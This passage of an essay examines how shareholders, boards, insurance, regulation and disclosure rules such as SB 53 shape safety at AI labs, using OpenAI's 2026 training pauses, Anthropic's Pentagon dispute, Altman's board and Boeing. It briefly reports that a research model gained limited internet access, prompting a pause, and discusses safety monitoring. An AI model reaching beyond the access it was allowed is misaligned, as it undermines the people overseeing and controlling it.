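Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that index funds will do much even about climate change. The three largest index fund managers ran 167 funds that held ExxonMobil, and these funds were weighted towards energy companies, large companies and companies in rich countries. Managers also compete by charging low fees, so they can spend little on influencing companies, and rival funds would share any benefit without paying for it. If a manager runs both an energy fund and a global fund, the same policy may help one fund's clients and hurt the other's.

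Investors also care less about the distant future than society should. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1 percent of the economy and could prevent a $1 trillion loss in 2150. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, which many experts consider suitable for climate damage, the fund would pay up to $777 million today. At the 7 percent typical of private investors, it would pay only $1.6 million. This objection is much weaker for AI, because a serious accident could happen soon. If the loss were ten years away, the fund would pay up to about $8.2 billion at the 2 percent rate and $5.1 billion at the 7 percent rate.

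Tallarita also objects that many companies have a founder or other large owner who can resist index funds. This objection applies fully to AI labs. At Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, the founders can outvote all index funds combined.

Evidence on how diversified investors vote is mixed. Kwok and colleagues note that the hedge fund Engine No. 1 replaced three of ExxonMobil's 12 directors with people who had experience of the energy transition. The fund was small and needed the votes of much larger investors to do this. At Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, most outside votes went against AI proposals that asked only for reports, though the reported totals don't separate index funds from other owners. Requesting information would have been an easy first step for investors who thought AI threatened the rest of their portfolios.

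Many investors may not expect such a loss. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that some even consider the danger good for business, because companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. If they are right, a diversified fund might profit from the risk that, under the theory, it should try to prevent.

### Lawsuits, insurance and customers

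Liability can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health is an expensive example, but it came years after shareholders first raised the subject. In the table above, stronger liability would increase the share of the damage that shareholders bear. But victims would have to prove what caused their losses, and a lab worth $400 billion could not pay $2 trillion in damages. Shareholders' losses from liability, like their other losses, are therefore limited to the value of their shares.

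Compulsory insurance could make a lab pay for risk before an accident happens. The release in the example has a 2 percent chance of an accident, so an insurer covering the first $50 billion of damage would have to charge at least $1 billion. At that price, shareholders would still make $19 billion. Covering the full $2 trillion would cost at least $40 billion, which would make the release unprofitable. But it might be impossible to buy that much insurance. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

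Customers mainly demand safety for themselves. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its data, but may not care whether the same model helps someone else write malware. But some customers reward a company for restraint that benefits others, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, and to signs that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

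OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for this directly and that Anthropic itself saw no need to slow down.

OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

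At least one senior employee, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The company's August announcement mentioned no role for its directors, the Foundation's safety committee or its investors. The committee may have ordered the pause, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. Directors and investors have made no known statement about what they wanted in September.

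The pauses show that a lab's leaders will sometimes accept delays for safety without any visible threat to their jobs. But shareholders might have wanted the pauses too, because a model that broke into other companies' systems could bring lawsuits and new regulation. A better test would be a long delay that protected mainly outsiders while competitors kept going.

OpenAI's new rules also give some employees a limited power to stop work. If its safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can do this without removing anyone, although management could change the rule.

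### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to drop its limits on military use is a better example of a decision that mainly protected outsiders. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* that Dario Amodei said, before the Pentagon's deadline, the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand.

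The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The larger danger was that companies working for the military would have to stop using Claude. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $19 billion, with about 80 percent from business customers. If Anthropic had lost a fifth of that business, its revenue would have fallen by about $3 billion a year, or 15 times the value of the contract.

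Mathews (2026) spoke to six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, and they disagreed about what to do. One did not agree with the company's position, and another was disappointed that it had aired the dispute in public. Others supported Amodei, including Patrick Hable, who thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Six people are too few to represent roughly 270 investors, and the largest investors had far more influence.

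Reuters reported that the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were talking to other investors about possible solutions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and that some investors blamed Amodei for antagonizing officials. Investors told the company that they supported it but wanted a settlement. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, so silence did not always mean disapproval.

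Some investors thought Amodei could not give in without alienating important employees and the customers who admired his stance. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. These investors were treating employees and customers as people whose support he needed, even though neither group had a vote. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes an open letter in which groups including the Alphabet Workers Union linked Anthropic's refusal to their own campaigns over government contracts.

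Reuters, Mathews and Albergotti did not report what Anthropic's trustees or outside directors wanted, or describe any attempt to dismiss Amodei, so it is unclear whether he ever risked his job. The trust may have protected him by choosing directors who would tolerate a loss, or it may have made no difference.

A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

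The company kept growing. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, nearly as much as its annualized revenue in March. The refusal may have cost it some sales, but investors never had to decide whether to keep a leader whose principled decisions were visibly shrinking the company.

### Giving outsiders a say

OpenAI and Anthropic have given their boards unusually wide discretion to consider people other than shareholders, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review article. This discretion lets directors protect outsiders, but nobody loses a job for failing to use it. Several proposals would give outsiders a more direct say, though only some would change the winning coalition.

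Public directors would represent the people whom a lab's decisions affect. On a board of nine where dismissal takes five votes, a chief executive could ignore four public directors as long as the other five stayed loyal, but the four would need only one ally among the others to dismiss the chief executive. With five public directors, the chief executive would need the support of at least one of them.

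Who appoints public directors is just as important. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models. If it had chosen some of Anthropic's directors, those directors might have pressed Amodei to give in.

Worker directors would also join the winning coalition if they had enough seats. They would give staff formal votes in place of some of the informal power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. They would probably also understand the models better than most outsiders. If employees elected them by secret ballot, the directors would not owe their seats to the chief executive. But employees depend on the company for pay and often own its stock, so they may share shareholders' interest in a profitable release.

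A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question and give their opinion. An advisory panel would not change the winning coalition. But if a majority of a 101-person panel had to approve the chief executive each year, 51 of its members would become essential supporters. Drawing a new panel every year would also weaken the loyalty that selectorate theory describes, because no member could expect to keep a place under any leader. Members would need reliable information about the lab, and they could still be bribed during their year.

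Public ownership would replace the whole coalition. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes this for labs that cannot satisfy investors. The head of a nationalized lab would have to please officials, who need voters' support. But voters care about many things besides safety, and people in other countries would have no vote. A government-owned lab would also find it harder to refuse military requests.

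*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* favors letting people around the world invest in AI labs. Under the model in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, giving shares to people who had none could make a lab more cautious but never less cautious. But people with no savings still could not invest, and new shareholders would have little effect on a lab whose founders control the vote.

A regulator's veto would change what members of the winning coalition want without changing who belongs to it. If a regulator blocked the dangerous release in the example, the $20 billion profit would disappear, and shareholders would have good reason to replace a chief executive who kept wasting money on models the company couldn't sell. Strong shareholder rights would then help safety, because shareholders could punish the chief executive for ignoring the regulator's standards. In August 2026, American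 lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Power to block releases would not be enough, however, because some models are dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them. OpenAI stopped training in both August and September, so a regulator with authority only over releases would have had no say in either decision.

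## Whether they can see what the leader is doing

Directors who want safety can dismiss a reckless chief executive only if they learn of the recklessness, and much of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive.

Suppose a strict board would dismiss its chief executive for 80 percent of the reckless decisions it heard about, and a lenient board for 30 percent. If the strict board hears about a quarter of such decisions and the lenient board hears about all of them, the strict board acts on only 20 percent and the lenient board on 30 percent. The numbers are invented, but a leader who is easier to dismiss does have more reason to hide bad news.

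Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect serious misconduct directly. They think it has to rely on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Auditors check a listed company's accounts every year, but not whether an AI model is safe to release.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

Boards advise chief executives as well as supervising them. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, show how these two jobs can conflict. Their model has four steps:

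1. Shareholders choose a board with some degree of independence, I, between 0 and 1. More independent directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new business. The chief executive learns which options are worth considering and chooses whether to tell the board, which sometimes finds out by itself.
3. A board that knows the options studies them and learns which is best for shareholders. It also decides how hard to try to take control of the decision.
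4. If the board gains control, it chooses the best option it knows of. Otherwise it gives advice, and the chief executive decides.

The chief executive wants a slightly different option from the one shareholders would choose, and also values being in charge. Telling the board brings better advice, but an informed board tries harder to take over because it can do more good by deciding. The chief executive tells the board if

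V₀ − V₁ + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0

- V₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best option without useful advice.
- V₁ is the smaller uncertainty that remains after an informed board gives advice.
- b is the value the chief executive places on keeping control.

The benefit of better advice is V₀ − V₁. The rest of the formula covers interference by the board. Telling the board raises its chance of taking over by I × V₁. When an informed board takes over, it removes the remaining uncertainty, which is worth V₁ to the chief executive, but the chief executive loses b. If b is larger than V₁, telling a more independent board costs more. The chief executive will then share information only if I is no higher than

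(V₀ − V₁) / [V₁ × (b − V₁)]

For example, suppose better advice is worth $3 million to a chief executive, and losing control of the decision would cost them $20 million overall. If sharing information with a strict board raises the chance that it takes over the decision by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is $4 million, so the chief executive keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the increase is 10 points and the expected cost is $2 million, so the chief executive tells it everything.

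Shareholders may therefore do best with a board that is friendlier than they would otherwise want. If the chief executive cares little about control, shareholders can have a board that is both fully independent and fully informed. If not, they must either accept a friendlier board or keep a fully independent one that often lacks the facts. Adams and Ferreira prove that the friendlier board is better when directors are unlikely enough to discover the facts for themselves.

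Disagreement about goals makes the problem worse. The more the board's goals differ from the chief executive's, the more the board slants its advice to influence the decision, and the less useful that advice is. An informed board also has more reason to take over. If a lab's directors care much more about safety than its chief executive does, the model implies that the chief executive will share less information with them than with a like-minded board, although the safety-minded directors would make better use of it.

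Selectorate theory also implies that insecure leaders hide more, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued in their 2004 study of fraud. But they were explaining why managers mislead shareholders, while Adams and Ferreira explain why a chief executive might legally keep directors uninformed. Adams and Ferreira's model doesn't include the number of directors or the number of people who could replace them, so in it a board of five receives the same information as an equally independent board of 15.

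The two theories also suggest different reforms. Selectorate theory favors making the leader depend on more people. Adams and Ferreira would make the board friendlier or give it better access to information, and they warn that greater independence alone is not enough to improve governance. For safety, better access is more promising than a friendlier board. Their model assumes that even a friendly board wants what is best for shareholders, so it might learn all about a dangerous but profitable release and still approve it.

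### What OpenAI's directors say they did not know

OpenAI's former directors have given the most detailed public account of an AI lab's board lacking information. One of them, Helen Toner, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Sam Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors into dismissing him, according to Fortune (2024).

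Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. She testified in 2026 that they had found out through social media, and said she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things," as Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release and the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she has four children with Elon Musk, but she and Toner agree on this point.

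OpenAI's directors were responsible for putting the nonprofit's mission first, but they could not question the release of ChatGPT because they had not heard about it. Not telling them may have been less serious than it now looks. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and developers already had access to similar models, so its leaders may not have expected the launch to matter much.

Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The fund was investing $175 million from partners such as Microsoft, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Removes Sam Altman's Ownership Of Its Startup Fund*. In 2024, OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. The company said Altman's ownership was temporary and involved "no personal investment or financial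 interest from Sam," Quartz reports. If so, Altman was not hiding a profit, but the directors still could not judge for themselves whether the arrangement created a conflict of interest.

The most serious claims concern safety reviews. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

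Mira Murati testified under oath about a similar episode from her time as OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

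Murati's testimony does not establish that the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. The Mendocino Voice reports that David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed the lawyer's version was true, and the jury never decided whether it was. Murati still wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, and she pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had fired him.

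Under cross-examination, Altman said he disagreed with Toner, Murati and the two other witnesses who had called him dishonest. He blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" for his dismissal and said he was "not trying to deceive the board," according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." The accounts conflict on whether Altman was honest, but his own explanation, that there were misunderstandings, also implies that the board lacked a reliable picture of the company.

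The ChatGPT episode fits the Adams and Ferreira model poorly. If Ilya Sutskever was right that most of the board was friendly to Altman until the departures of 2023, Altman had little reason to hide the launch for fear of interference. A leader with a friendly board may not bother to report, because few directors will insist on it. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the chief executive always wants the board's advice.

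The directors learned much more once they had other sources. Toner said that in the autumn of 2023 two executives began telling the board about their own experiences with Altman, which they had not felt comfortable doing before. They also sent screenshots and other documents. She said that many employees feared retaliation if they criticized him. So the evidence existed inside the company for some time before it reached people who could act on it.

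Altman made his return conditional on a new board that was stable and "would work with me," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In the model, a chief executive would share more information with such a board. But Altman was chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company when he testified, so both boards could rely on him for their facts.

### Boeing and the duty to ask

Boeing had no controlling founder and many thousands of shareholders when two of its 737 MAX planes crashed. The first crash, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 157. In both crashes, software responding to a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

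Shareholders later sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. According to their complaint, which drew on Boeing's board records, no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety before the crashes. The audit committee focused on financial risks. The full board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and did not require management to report on it, and employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. Management told the board much more about production and costs than about safety.

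After the first crash, Boeing's directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. They mostly accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. Shareholders had no better information. The stock reached a record high of about $440 on March 1, 2019, nine days before the second crash, so an investor who judged the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, by the share price would have been pleased with him.

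Even after the second crash, shareholders re-elected every director at the annual meeting in April 2019 and rejected a proposal to replace Muilenburg as chair of the board. The board removed him as chair in October and forced him out as chief executive in December, more than nine months after the crash. By then, regulators around the world had grounded the plane and Boeing had announced that it would stop making it. Muilenburg left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. The grounding was costing Boeing billions of dollars, so the dismissal does not clearly show that the directors would have removed him for the safety failure alone.

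Directors of Delaware companies have a legal duty to oversee the company in good faith. They can violate it by making no serious attempt to set up a reporting system, or by consciously ignoring warnings from such a system. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue both kinds of claim against Boeing's directors (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The court considered airplane safety so central to Boeing's business that the board needed its own way of monitoring it and could not rely on occasional reports at management's discretion. It also treated the first crash as a warning that the directors had ignored.

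That ruling came before trial, so the court had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The two sides then settled for $237.5 million without an admission of wrongdoing. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families, who had separate claims. Boeing also agreed to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsman for employees who did safety work on behalf of the federal regulator.

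The ruling matters for AI labs because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are all Delaware companies. A court could easily conclude that catastrophic risk is as central to a company developing the most capable AI as crashes are to an aircraft maker. But the duty mainly requires directors to seek information and respond to it in good faith, so directors who receive regular safety reports, discuss them and then approve a reckless release would be much harder to sue successfully. Shareholders also have to bring the case, usually after something has gone wrong.

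A reporting system doesn't guarantee safety either. Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. A committee several levels above the factory floor could not inspect every bolt. It could ask whether the factory recorded such work properly, but it depended on getting an honest answer.

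### Who gets the facts

A lab can give its directors better information, or a government can require the lab to inform others. Who receives the information matters for accountability because most people who might learn about a problem cannot dismiss the lab's leader.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the most advanced AI models and includes several kinds of disclosure. The table compares them with two measures that go beyond the law.

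| Measure | Who gets the facts | Can they dismiss the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and model reports (SB 53) | The public | No |
| Incident reports (SB 53) | A state agency | No |
| Protected reports to the authorities (SB 53) | The state attorney general or federal authorities | No |
| Anonymous internal reports (SB 53) | Officers and directors | Directors can |
| A board safety committee with its own staff | Some of the directors | Yes, if enough other directors agree |
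| Outside evaluators inside the lab | Whoever the evaluators report to | Only if they report to the board |

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so shareholders cannot use them to judge the chief executive. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

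The anonymous reporting channel is the part of SB 53 that most directly addresses what happened at OpenAI. Large developers must provide one for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. An employee who believed the chief executive had lied to avoid a safety review could therefore warn the directors without relying on the chief executive to pass the message on.

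Directors may have to wait up to three months for a warning through this channel, and the company could have released the model by then. The rule covers only some employees, and only their concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the law, so a general pattern of dishonesty might not qualify. It also does not require Anthropic to share the reports with the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are neither officers nor directors. The trustees would have to ask for the reports or hear about them from the directors they elected.

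SB 53 makes the channel less risky to use by forbidding companies to punish these employees for raising such concerns with the authorities or with managers who can investigate. It doesn't similarly protect employees who go to the press. After three safety researchers were dismissed, OpenAI's employees may still doubt that the law would save their jobs. They would have to decide whether to take the risk before knowing if a court would award them compensation.

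A safety committee's own staff could read test results, interview researchers and check whether a review had taken place, so the committee would not have to wait for a complaint. Without staff, it would depend on the chief executive for information, just as the full board does. Adams and Ferreira consider a similar arrangement, common in Germany, in which one board advises the managers and another supervises them. In their model, a chief executive who strongly values control tells the advisers everything and the supervisors nothing. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it would first need to know that something was wrong with the model.

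The committee's staff would also need some independence from management. If the chief executive set their pay and could dismiss them, they would have the same reasons to stay silent as other employees. The directors could hire the staff and control their budget, but the staff would probably still have to rely on the lab's engineers to explain unfamiliar systems.

Outside evaluators could reduce that dependence. Labs already let some outside groups test models before release, but an evaluator working inside a lab could also watch training and see how the company uses its models. If the evaluators reported to a regulator with the power to stop dangerous work, they could make the lab safer without making its chief executive easier to dismiss. Evaluators who reported only to the chief executive would add expertise but no accountability. A lab that chose and paid its own evaluators might avoid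 the most critical ones.

Requiring evaluators to report to both the regulator and the directors would avoid much of this problem. In the Adams and Ferreira model, a strict board loses information only when it depends on the chief executive to provide it. If the board always learned the facts from someone else, shareholders would have no reason to prefer a friendlier board.
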